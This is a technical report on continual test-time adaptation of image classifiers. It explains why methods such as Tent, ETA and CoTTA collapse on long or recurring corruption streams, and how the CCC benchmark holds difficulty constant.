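# Long and recurring test streams for detecting collapse in continual test-time adaptation

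## Background: models that keep learning from unlabelled test data

Test-time adaptation (TTA) techniques update a trained machine-learning model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. In continual TTA, the input conditions keep changing, for example from fog to snow to darkness, and the model carries its updates forward from one condition to the next. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list.

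An adapting model can gain accuracy for thousands of images and then lose it all, so a method may pass a short test but fail a longer one. Researchers therefore build long test streams, which are ordered sequences of up to millions of images. The tester has the true labels, but the model never receives them. Some streams shift gradually from one condition to another, while others repeat the same conditions many times.

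### Distribution shift and the adaptation loop

A classifier learns from a fixed collection of labelled images, the source data, and works best on images that resemble them. If a driving system has learned from photographs taken in clear daylight, it may well mistake a truck for a bus in fog, which flattens the contrast and hides the edges. This mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is applied to is called a distribution shift. The fog example is a covariate shift, meaning that the images have changed but the right answer for any given image has not. Nearly all work on continual test-time adaptation (TTA) deals with covariate shift, according to a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*.

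The model as it stood at the end of training is the source model. Testers run a frozen copy of it on the same stream as a reference. The adapting copy starts from the same weights and goes through a loop. A batch of images arrives, often 64 of them. The model predicts a class for each, and the tester scores those predictions. The algorithm then computes a loss, a number to be made smaller, from the predictions alone, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

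θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, xₜ for the batch, L for the loss and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. Each update is called an adaptation step. The batch is then discarded and the next one arrives. At 64 images a batch, a stream of 750,000 images takes about 11,700 steps.

Methods differ on whether the model updates before or after making the prediction that is scored. In the version above, it updates afterwards, so its predictions on a batch don't benefit from adapting to that batch. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023), the model adapts to a batch before giving its final answer.

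Early TTA experiments reset the model to its source weights before each new type of corruption. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) laid out the continual setting, which drops that reset, so weight changes made on foggy images carry over to snowy ones. The model also has no source data and gets no signal when the conditions change.

### Entropy minimization

Without labels, the loss has to come from the predictions themselves. The method Tent, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), *Tent*, uses their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

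H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The case for minimizing it is empirical. On corrupted images, predictions with low entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy.

Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.70 for "car" and 0.30 for "truck". The entropy is 0.61, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, and the gap z between the two class scores is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −p(1 − p)z, where p is the probability of "car". Here the slope is −0.18, so an entropy-minimisation step of size 1 widens the gap to 1.03 and raises p to 0.74. Four more steps raise p to 0.77, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.87, and the entropy falls to 0.39.

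This calculation doesn't use the true label. If the picture shows a car, the model has become more confident in a correct answer, but if it shows a truck, the probability of the correct answer has dropped from 0.30 to 0.13, and any later correction must be larger.

The car-and-truck sum is right for one image in isolation but a poor guide to a batch, because each step in a real network changes weights that all images share. Tent relies on this sharing. Minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all probability to the top class, so Tent computes the loss over a whole batch and changes only parameters common to it. A misclassified image can then become correctly classified because of how the other images changed the weights. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, took ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise and removed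 the 45% that the model had classified correctly at the start. Adapting on the remainder still raised accuracy on separate held-out images by 10.50%, compared with 12.38% when nothing was removed.

In test-time adaptation (TTA), an update based on a wrong prediction changes the weights that classify the next batch. This may produce more wrong predictions, which then drive the next update. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls the general problem confirmation bias, in which a network that trains on its own incorrect answers becomes more confident in them and harder to change. Some of the data in that study had true labels, and one remedy was to guarantee a minimum number of labelled images in each batch. TTA has no labels, so it can't use this remedy. Press and colleagues found that entropy minimization first raises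 accuracy and then, after enough steps, lowers it. The turning point depends on the data. When accuracy falls below that of the source model, researchers commonly say that the model has collapsed.

### Batch normalization and the batch-statistics baseline

Tent leaves most of the network alone. It works on the batch normalization layers, and so do many of its successors.

Inside a network each layer produces a set of channels, grids of numbers that respond to some pattern in the image. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training, puts every channel on a common scale. It subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

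x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

During training, μ and σ are computed from the current batch. In ordinary use, the network switches to averages stored from the training data, so its prediction for one picture does not depend on the others in the batch.

Under a distribution shift, the stored averages are wrong. If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clear photographs, and fog lowers both to 0.5, normalizing with the old values centres the channel on −1.5 instead of 0, with half the spread that the later layers were trained on. Recomputing μ and σ on the test batch corrects this. A model that does so without updating any weights is the batch-statistics baseline, which appears in papers under names such as BN, BN adaptation and TestBN.

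Re-estimating the batch-normalization statistics from test data is a simple but strong baseline. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, and raised accuracy over a standard set of corruptions from 39.2% to 50.7%. The per-batch form also suits long tests because it carries nothing from one batch to the next, so early errors cannot affect later batches. Tent amounts to this baseline plus gradient steps on γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, so the difference in accuracy between the two measures how much the learning helped or hurt.

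This baseline depends on the size and class mix of each batch. Schneider and colleagues found that, using test statistics alone, it needed about eight images per batch to beat the unadapted model, and the benefit levelled off at around 16 to 32. For smaller batches they blend the training and test statistics, μ = N/(N + n) · μ_source + n/(N + n) · μ_test, where n is the number of test images and N is the number of images the training statistics count as. If a batch of foggy images contains almost nothing but trucks, its mean and standard deviation reflect the trucks as much as the fog. This problem is constant in streams with temporally correlated labels, where images of one class arrive close together. The baseline can't be used with some newer architectures, including the common vision transformers, because they have no batch normalization layers.

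### Teacher and student

A second family of methods tries to get better training targets than the model's own latest guess. It keeps two copies of the network, both starting from the source weights. The student learns by gradient steps. The teacher supplies the targets, known as pseudo-labels, and takes no gradient steps of its own. After each step its weights become a moving average of the student's:

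teacher ← β · teacher + (1 − β) · student

(This β is a smoothing factor, unrelated to the shift in batch normalization.) Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, devised the arrangement for learning from partly labelled data. Wang, Fink and colleagues brought it to TTA with CoTTA, their method for the continual setting. CoTTA's loss is −Σ q_c log p_c, where q is the teacher's prediction and p the student's. If the model serves as its own teacher, q equals p and the loss is the entropy, so Tent is the case with no separate teacher. In most of these methods, the teacher also gives the final answer that the tester scores.

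Averaging smooths out individual bad updates. With β at 0.999, the usual value, each step moves the teacher a thousandth of the way to the student. But the source model's share of the average shrinks with every step. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that after n steps the source weights make up a share βⁿ of the teacher, and past versions of the student make up the rest. At 0.999, that share falls to half after 693 steps, or about 44,000 images in batches of 64, and below 1% after about 4,600 steps.

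### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Nearly all the long streams use the same set of synthetic image corruptions. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 algorithmic corruptions to each validation image in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
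| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, low resolution, lossy compression |

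ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the same 50,000 photographs, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. Researchers often use four additional corruptions, which are not part of the main set, to choose settings such as the learning rate without using the test data.

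CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions and five severities to the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. It takes far less compute to run, and researchers test many methods on it first.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built these sets to measure fixed networks and asked that nobody train on them. TTA does update models on them, but without the labels. Schneider and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that a car in a sandstorm, or a factory camera with a dusty lens, takes many pictures with the same flaw. A test that treats each picture separately, they argue, underestimates what a model could achieve.

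Continual tests usually join the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one stream. The full ImageNet-C set has 50,000 images per corruption, while Maharana and colleagues give 5,000 as the common setting in continual work. Two papers can therefore both report ImageNet-C results from streams that differ tenfold in length.

### The methods under test

Twelve methods recur in long-stream experiments. The first four minimize entropy.

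- Tent adjusts the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers to lower the entropy of each batch.
- ETA, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, does the same but skips images with uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones.
- EATA is ETA with a penalty on changes to the weights that matter most for uncorrupted images.
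- SAR looks for weights in a flat region of the entropy loss, where a small disturbance does little harm.

The next six use a teacher and a student, some with the source model as an extra anchor.

- CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of an image when the source model's confidence is low, and at each step restores a small random portion of the student's weights to their source values.
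- RoTTA trains from a memory of stored images that it keeps balanced across classes.
- AdaContrast corrects pseudo-labels by comparing an image with similar earlier ones, and trains the network to give two altered views of one image similar internal features.
- PETAL extends CoTTA with a penalty derived from a probability distribution over the source weights, and chooses which weights to restore by their estimated importance.
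- PeTTA tracks how far the model's internal features have drifted from the source model's, and adapts more cautiously as the drift grows.
- TRIBE adds the source model to the teacher and student as a third network.

The last two draw on the source weights directly.

- ROID continually blends the adapted weights with the source weights.
- RDumb, which Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) introduced in the paper *RDumb* as a deliberately simple comparison, adapts with ETA's loss and returns to the source weights at a fixed interval, every 1,000 steps in the original version.

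## What short, single-pass tests failed to show

The earliest TTA tests could not reveal slow collapse because researchers restored the source weights before damage could build up. Between 2020 and 2023, they dropped that reset, joined the corruptions into one stream, repeated whole streams and then extended them to millions of images. Each change exposed failures that earlier tests had not revealed.

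### Fresh weights for every corruption

In the Tent paper, Wang and colleagues treated the 75 corrupted copies in ImageNet-C as separate tests. The model started each test from the source weights and went through the images once, which takes about 780 adaptation steps. Tent averaged 56.0% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the batch-statistics baseline. More adaptation seemed to help, since a model trained on photographs of house numbers and adapted to handwritten digits reached 90.0% accuracy after one pass and 91.8% after ten. But Tent lowered the accuracy of a model trained on handwritten digits from 28.7% to 20.2% when adapting it to house numbers, so it could do worse than the source model even on a single fixed condition.

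Niu and colleagues later ran Tent on the severity-5 images under three reset schedules, and the results depended heavily on the schedule. With a reset after every batch, Tent averaged 30.6% accuracy over the 15 corruptions, below the 33.5% they recorded for batch-statistics adaptation. With a reset only between corruptions, it averaged 42.6% and beat the source model on all 15. With no resets, its accuracy dropped towards zero after the first three corruptions, on clean photographs as well as corrupted ones. Carrying updates forward produced both Tent's gains and its collapse. EATA, the method Niu and colleagues proposed, averaged 47.8% with resets between corruptions and 48.0% without, so it appeared safe to run without resets.

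### One continuous stream

The CoTTA paper made testing without a reset between corruptions standard. Besides the abrupt streams at severity 5, Wang and colleagues built a gradual version of CIFAR-10-C, in which the severity climbs from 1 to 5 and back down to 1 before the next corruption begins. The mean accuracies below are in percent, and CIFAR-100-C is the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C.

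| Stream | Source model | Batch-statistics baseline | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, abrupt | 56.5 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, gradual | 75.2 | 86.3 | 69.3 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C, abrupt | 53.6 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 67.5 |
| ImageNet-C, abrupt, ten orders | 17.6 | 27.9 | 33.5 | 37.0 |

Tent collapsed on two of the four tests. On CIFAR-100-C, its accuracy fell from 62.8% on the first corruption to 9.6% on the last, where the source model scored 58.8%. On the abrupt CIFAR-10-C stream, it lost its early lead over the batch-statistics baseline after three corruptions but stayed far more accurate than the source model. On ImageNet-C, it showed no sign of collapse.

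The ImageNet-C result depended heavily on the length of the stream. At the usual 5,000 images per corruption, the whole stream takes fewer than 1,200 steps. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) still uses this short form. The full set gives a stream of 750,000 images, which Press and colleagues call Concatenated ImageNet-C, or CIN-C, in *RDumb*. On that stream they measured Tent's accuracy at 15.6% and the source model's at 18.0%, whereas Tent had been 16 points above the source model on the short stream. Different groups ran the short and long tests, so other settings may have differed, but Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, changed only the number of images per corruption and saw the same pattern across many methods.

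### Ten visits to the same four conditions

The CoTTA paper's main evidence for long-term stability comes from a different task. Wang and colleagues took Segformer-B5, a transformer network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and adapted it to scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They used 400 images of each condition and went through the four conditions ten times, so the model saw 1,600 distinct images and 16,000 in total. The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area that the two regions cover together, and then averages over classes. Averaging the four conditions gives these scores, in percent:

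| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 4 | Visit 7 | Visit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Batch-statistics baseline | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Tent | 56.7 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 47.8 |
| CoTTA | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |

Tent matched the source model on the first pass through the test stream but was nine points below it by the tenth, a decline that a single-pass test would have missed. CoTTA scored the same on the tenth pass as on the first.

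*Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) soon reported similar results from a second repeated test. It started from a classifier trained on photographs and cycled it through paintings, clip art and sketches. Tent deteriorated quickly, while CoTTA kept improving. After each cycle, the experimenters also tested a throwaway copy of the model on the original photographs. CoTTA's losses there were small and grew linearly, while Tent's grew faster than linearly. As late as 2026, the survey by Maharana and colleagues cited multi-round experiments as evidence of CoTTA's "remarkable stability".

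With one image per batch, the ten-visit test runs for 16,000 adaptation steps, more than a full pass through CIN-C takes at 64 images a batch. But it covered only four conditions and 1,600 images, and its network had only one batch normalization layer, which put Tent and the batch-statistics baseline at a disadvantage. CoTTA's settings also matter. Wang and colleagues give a restoration rate of 1% of weights per step for all their experiments, whereas Press and colleagues describe a rate of 0.1% in theirs. A given weight returns to its source value every 100 steps on average at the higher rate and every 1,000 at the lower one. CoTTA's flat line is therefore good evidence about that network with those settings, but rather weak evidence about a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

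### The same methods on CIN-C and CCC

Press, Schneider and colleagues presented the first version of Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) at a 2022 workshop. In a CCC run, one corruption fades into the next while the source model's accuracy stays near a chosen level. *RDumb* later reported the full comparison with CIN-C, with runs of 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 adaptation steps.

Press and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and batches of 64 throughout, with the learning rates from the methods' original implementations. They ran every method on ten orderings of CIN-C and on 27 CCC runs, covering every combination of three difficulty levels, three speeds of change and three orderings. The source model's target accuracy is 34% on CCC-Easy, 17% on CCC-Medium and 2% on CCC-Hard.

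The tests include three methods not yet described in this report. RPL trains a student on a teacher's pseudo-labels with a loss that is robust to wrong labels. SLR replaces entropy with a similar loss and adds a term that pushes the model to spread its predictions over the classes. CPL uses a loss that was itself learned. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over whole runs.

| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
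|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch-statistics baseline | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| SLR | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CPL | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| RPL | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

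CIN-C did reveal the collapse of Tent, SLR and CPL, which all scored below the source model there and on every level of CCC. It did not reveal the collapse of RPL, CoTTA and ETA. RPL's result might still have raised suspicion, since it was ten points below the batch-statistics baseline on CIN-C, but CoTTA and ETA beat both that baseline and the source model.

ETA's failure is the most serious one that the short tests did not reveal. ETA came second on CIN-C but was barely above guessing on CCC-Medium. EATA, which adds a penalty to ETA, scored two points lower than ETA on CIN-C but 34 points higher on CCC-Medium. Anyone choosing between the two on CIN-C results would therefore have picked ETA.

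Press and colleagues also built a single-pass stream from the 12 corruptions of ImageNet-3DCC, which takes scene geometry into account, and averaged results over ten orderings. This stream was little better at exposing collapse. RPL scored 30.0%, just below the source model's 31.5%, while CoTTA reached 37.6% and ETA 42.7%.

EATA passed every ResNet-50 test but failed with a vision transformer. With that network, it scored above the source model on CIN-C (44.4% against 40.1%) but below it on CCC-Medium (38.5% against 42.0%) and CCC-Hard (8.6% against 22.0%). Of the nine architectures that Press and colleagues tried on CCC-Medium, the vision transformer was the only one on which EATA scored below the source model. On CCC-Hard, EATA scored below the source model on all three transformer-type networks. Doubling the penalty lowered the vision transformer's CCC-Medium score from 38.5% to 16.5%.

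EATA's official code uses clean ImageNet images to estimate which weights the penalty should protect. Press and colleagues considered this a breach of the rule against using data from the training distribution, so they used the first 2,000 images of the test stream instead. The penalty in their runs therefore protects weights that matter for corrupted images, and the official version might have behaved differently on the transformer.

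### Three faults in CIN-C

Press and colleagues attribute the missed collapses to three properties of CIN-C: it is too short, its difficulty varies widely from one corruption to the next, and its conditions change only abruptly.

CoTTA's accuracy on CIN-C was falling but still above the source model's when the stream ended. At 750,000 images, the stream was too short to show whether accuracy would level off there or keep falling.

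Difficulty varies widely between corruptions. In the results of Niu and colleagues, the source model correctly classifies 58.9% of brightness images and 1.8% of images with impulse noise. A falling accuracy curve can therefore mean either a failing model or a harder corruption, and a late run of easy images can hide damage to the model. The order of the corruptions also affects the results. The standard sequence opens with the three noise corruptions, the hardest of the 15 for the source model, so a method makes about its first 2,300 updates on its least reliable predictions. Averaging over ten orders reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

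Holding difficulty constant did not make every result steady, however. Press and colleagues report a spread of 7.7 points for SLR on CIN-C and 18.4 points on CCC-Easy, where the mean was only 22.2%, so some runs evidently went far better than others.

The main objection to abrupt changes is that they are unrealistic. Day turns to night gradually, and dust builds up slowly on a lens. A stream made only of sudden jumps doesn't include gradual change, and a method that handles jumps may not handle drift.

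### How far the comparison isolates length

CCC changes all three properties at once, so the table alone doesn't show which of them exposed ETA and CoTTA. CCC also repeats corruptions and can apply two to any image. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lists the repetition as a contributor to collapse in CCC, alongside the long duration and the even difficulty. On CCC-Medium, changing from one corruption to the next takes 34 small stages on average. At 2,000 images a stage, a run contains about 110 such changes among 15 corruptions, whereas CIN-C shows each corruption once.

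That same configuration, CCC-Medium at 2,000 images a stage, is the closest match to CIN-C. Press and colleagues describe the two as roughly equal in difficulty and speed of change. The published averages pool it with the slower and faster runs, but they still put a limit on when ETA failed. An accuracy of 1.1% over 7.5 million images is about 82,500 correct answers. A model that kept pace with the source model's 17.3% would have used up that total after

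0.011 × 7,500,000 / 0.173 ≈ 477,000 images.

In the average run, ETA's cumulative accuracy was therefore below the source model's by that point at the latest. Yet ETA completed all 750,000 images of CIN-C with 43.8% accuracy. Since ETA failed on CCC within fewer images than CIN-C contains, the cause must be the content of the stream, not CCC's extra length.

Difficulty is the most likely explanation. CCC-Easy is as long as CCC-Medium and changes in the same smooth way, but ETA averaged 41.4% on it, seven points above the source model. CIN-C is about as hard as CCC-Medium on average, but unlike CCC-Medium it includes easy stretches, such as brightness, during which an adapting model may recover.

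The same calculation gives a limit of about 3.3 million images for CoTTA and about 1.2 million for RPL. Both could have failed after CIN-C ends, and CoTTA's downward trend on CIN-C is consistent with a slow decline that a longer run would reveal. Length remains a plausible cause for these two methods, though the comparison does not prove it.

Smooth transitions seem the least likely cause of collapse. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (Döbler, Marsden and Yang, 2022) cites earlier findings that pseudo-labels are more reliable when conditions shift gradually, which would make collapse less likely on a smooth stream. Tent's collapse on the gradual version of CIFAR-10-C does not clearly contradict this, because that stream also had nine severity stages for every one in the abrupt version, and the source model, which Tent had to beat, scored much higher on its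 milder images.

A long stream does not guarantee collapse either. Press and colleagues ran Tent, which has no protection against collapse, on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5, and it did not collapse. Sójka and colleagues, however, found that a CoTTA variant with a very slow-moving teacher degraded when they repeated the CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times.

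## Building a stream of gradually changing corruptions

To build a CCC run, the tester first measures how hard every mixture of two corruptions is, then finds a route through mixtures of similar difficulty and samples images for each point along it. The 2022 workshop version by Press and colleagues already had the main elements: two corruptions at once, finer severities, and random walks from one corruption type to another. *RDumb* gives the full procedure.

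### Two corruptions on every image

ImageNet-C has only five severities per corruption, too few for a smooth change. Press and colleagues interpolate between the corruption settings for those five to get 21 levels, from 0 (no corruption) to 5 in steps of 0.25. For example, if a blur had a radius of 4 pixels at severity 2 and 6 pixels at severity 3 (invented figures), its radius at severity 2.25 would be 4.5 pixels.

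Every image receives two corruptions, one after the other. The tuple (c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂) describes the mixture, where c₁ and c₂ are the corruption types and s₁ and s₂ are their severities. For example, (fog, 3, snow, 0.5) is moderately heavy fog with a trace of snow. Lowering s₁ while raising s₂ gradually turns the fog into snow.

The order of the two corruptions matters, so noise-then-blur and blur-then-noise count as separate pairs. Blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise away, but noise added after blurring stays sharp.

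### Measuring the difficulty of every mixture

Severity numbers are a poor guide to difficulty, since the source model is far less accurate on some corruptions than on others at the same severity. Press and colleagues therefore measured difficulty directly. They applied each mixture to the same 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and recorded a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on them, which they call the mixture's baseline accuracy.

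Fifteen corruptions give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, and each pair has 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of severities. The total is

210 × 441 × 5,000 = 463,050,000 corrupted images.

This calibration took up much of the project's computing. It produced 210 grids of accuracies, one for each ordered pair.

With 5,000 images per mixture, a measured accuracy of 17% has a standard error of √(0.17 × 0.83 / 5,000), or about half a percentage point. Someone repeating the calibration for a different network could use 500 images instead. That would cut the total to 46 million images and raise the standard error to about 1.7 points.

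### Finding a path through a grid

A path begins with the first corruption alone, so s₂ is 0. Each move either lowers s₁ by 0.25 or raises s₂ by 0.25. The path ends when s₁ reaches 0, which leaves the second corruption alone. Many paths satisfy these rules, and the builder wants one that keeps accuracy near the target.

The grid below is an invented example of motion blur turning into snow, with whole-number severities to keep it small. Each entry is the source model's accuracy in percent, and the target accuracy is 17%.

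| | Snow 0 | Snow 1 | Snow 2 | Snow 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur 3 | 18 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Blur 2 | 25 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Blur 1 | 48 | 31 | 18 | 11 |
| Blur 0 | 76 | 47 | 29 | 16 |

The main text of *RDumb* describes choosing one move at a time. The path starts at blur 3 without snow, where the accuracy of 18% is the closest to 17% in the first column. The next move leads either to blur 2 (25%) or to snow 1 (12%), and 12% is nearer the target. Continuing in this way gives

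18 → 12 → 19 → 12 → 18 → 11 → 16.

Every point on this path is within six points of the target, and the average is 15.1%.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix works differently. It compares whole paths and takes the one whose average accuracy is closest to the target. In this grid that path is

18 → 25 → 19 → 12 → 18 → 11 → 16,

which averages exactly 17%. It hits the average by replacing a 12% point with a 25% one, so it strays further from the target at that point than the first path ever does. Easy and hard points can cancel out in an average. A builder who wants steady accuracy throughout could instead add up the distances from the target at each point and take the path with the smallest sum. Here that rule picks the first path, with a sum of 21 against 24. The real grids have quarter-unit moves, so neighbouring points should differ less than they do here, and the choice of rule should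 matter less.

The targets also differ between the paper, which gives 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard, and the code from Press and colleagues, which uses 40%, 20% and 0%. A run whose name begins with "baseline_20" is therefore a CCC-Medium run. The frozen ResNet-50's scores on the finished streams are close to the paper's figures. Random cropping probably explains part of the gap with the code's targets, since a crop can remove part of the object.

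### From one path to a full run

Each point on the path is one stage of the stream. At each point, the builder draws a fixed number of photographs at random from the validation set, crops each one randomly, sometimes mirrors it, and then applies the two corruptions. When the path ends, the second corruption becomes the first, the builder draws a new second corruption at random, and a new path begins. The process repeats until the run reaches 7.5 million images, though it could continue indefinitely.

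A run has three settings:

- The difficulty level is Easy, Medium or Hard.
- The speed is 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per stage. A higher number means a slower change, although the code labels it "transition speed".
- The order of corruptions comes from one of three random seeds, numbered 43, 44 and 45.

Together these give 27 runs, nine at each level, and 202.5 million images in all. The published code streams them from the cloud by default, so a tester doesn't have to generate or store them.

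Transitions differ in length because the paths do. The average CCC-Medium transition has 33.9 stages. At 2,000 images per stage, that is 33.9 × 2,000 = 67,800 images, so a run of 7,500,000 images contains about 111 transitions (7,500,000 / 67,800). The same calculation for the other settings gives the last three columns of the table below.

| Level | Stages per transition, range | Stages per transition, mean | Transitions per run at 1,000 images a stage | At 2,000 | At 5,000 |
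|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC-Easy | 11–36 | 22.8 | 329 | 164 | 66 |
| CCC-Medium | 21–41 | 33.9 | 221 | 111 | 44 |
| CCC-Hard | 41 | 41 | 183 | 91 | 37 |

Every CCC-Hard transition has exactly 41 stages, the most that the rules allow: a starting point, 20 moves to lower the first corruption from severity 5 to 0, and 20 to raise the second from 0 to 5. This makes sense if the code's target accuracy is zero, because no mixture is then too hard and the search takes the hardest route it can find. Each transition therefore begins and ends with a single corruption at full strength. The source model averages 18% accuracy on such images in CIN-C, so CCC-Hard probably has short, easier stretches at these points. They can't be long or frequent, because the source model averages only about 1.5% over whole runs.

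With batches of 64, an adapting model takes about 16 steps per stage at the fastest speed and 78 at the slowest. An average CCC-Medium transition lasts about 530 steps at the fastest speed, 1,060 at the middle speed and 2,650 at the slowest. The middle figure happens to be close to RDumb's reset interval of 1,000 steps, but RDumb doesn't seem to depend on this match. In the replication by *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, its CCC-Medium accuracy rose steadily from the fastest speed to the slowest rather than peaking at the middle speed.

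### Reading an accuracy curve when difficulty is constant

Suppose a method's accuracy falls from 40% to 25% over 100,000 images. On CIN-C, the tester has to compare the method with the source model on each corruption to rule out a harder corruption as the cause. On CCC-Medium, the source model's accuracy stays near 17% throughout, so the stream has not become harder for that model, and the tester can attribute most of the method's 15-point fall to its updates. The threshold for collapse is also nearly constant, and the point where the method's smoothed accuracy curve crosses it shows roughly when the method failed.

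Constant difficulty also makes runs comparable. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* measured source-model accuracies between 16.57% and 17.20% across the nine CCC-Medium runs. Differences in image difficulty therefore can't explain why ETA scored about 25% on one of these runs and about 3% on another.

The builder holds difficulty constant only for the frozen network, and a mixture that is hard for that network may be easier for an adapted one. The batch-statistics baseline provides a check on this, since any variation in its scores must come from the stream. In the results of Press and colleagues, the spread of its accuracy across runs was 0.74 points on CCC-Medium and 0.31 on CCC-Hard, compared with 0.21 and 0.02 for the source model. Some stretches of a run are evidently easier to adapt to than others, so small rises and falls in a method's curve still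 need careful interpretation. Plotting the batch-statistics baseline alongside the source model would help.

Comparing a method with the source model is also less informative on CCC-Hard, because the source model scores only about 1.5% and guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. A method that has lost nearly all its accuracy scores little more than a point below the source model, while one that scores 2% passes despite being useless in practice.

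Constant difficulty also removes the easy stretches that may have helped ETA avoid collapse on CIN-C. An outdoor camera has clear days between foggy ones, so a method that collapses on CCC-Medium could work for longer there. CCC is better suited to showing that a method can collapse than to predicting when a deployed model would fail.

### Difficulty for other networks

The calibration uses one ResNet-50, so a given difficulty level can be harder or easier for other networks. When Press and colleagues ran nine frozen networks on CCC-Medium, accuracy ranged from 12.2% for the smaller ResNet-18 to 47.8% for a much larger network trained on heavily altered images.

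On CCC-Hard, their vision transformer scored 22.0%, while *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reports 14.8% for a transformer of the same design. The ResNet-50's score on CCC-Medium, 17.3%, falls between the two, so CCC-Hard is roughly as difficult for a vision transformer as CCC-Medium is for a ResNet-50. If a method does well on CCC-Hard with one network and badly with the other, the tester can't attribute the whole difference to how well the method suits each architecture.

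Press and colleagues report that the accuracy of frozen vision transformers is also stable on CCC. In the later replication, the transformer's accuracy varied by 0.2 points across the CCC-Easy runs and by 0.6 points at each of the other two difficulty levels. The transformer's curve therefore still has a nearly flat reference line, though at a different accuracy. A tester who needs a particular baseline accuracy, say 17% for a transformer, would have to recalibrate the grids and find new paths.

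### Repeated photographs and missing corruptions

A run has 7.5 million images made from the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, so each photograph appears about 150 times. At 2,000 images per stage, that is about once every 25 stages. The crop, flip and corruptions vary, but the underlying scene and its correct label repeat. Press and colleagues write that their process can generate very long datasets without reusing images, and Sójka and colleagues describe CCC as having no repetitions. Both statements are true only of the finished images.

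A CCC run therefore tests a method over many updates but not many scenes. Repeating photographs could hurt a method if it makes the same mistake on a photograph each time and reinforces it. Repetition could also help, because the mix of objects never changes. A run with fresh photographs throughout would show which effect is larger.

Each stage samples at random from the whole validation set, which also keeps the classes mixed. CCC in its standard form therefore doesn't test methods on temporally correlated labels.

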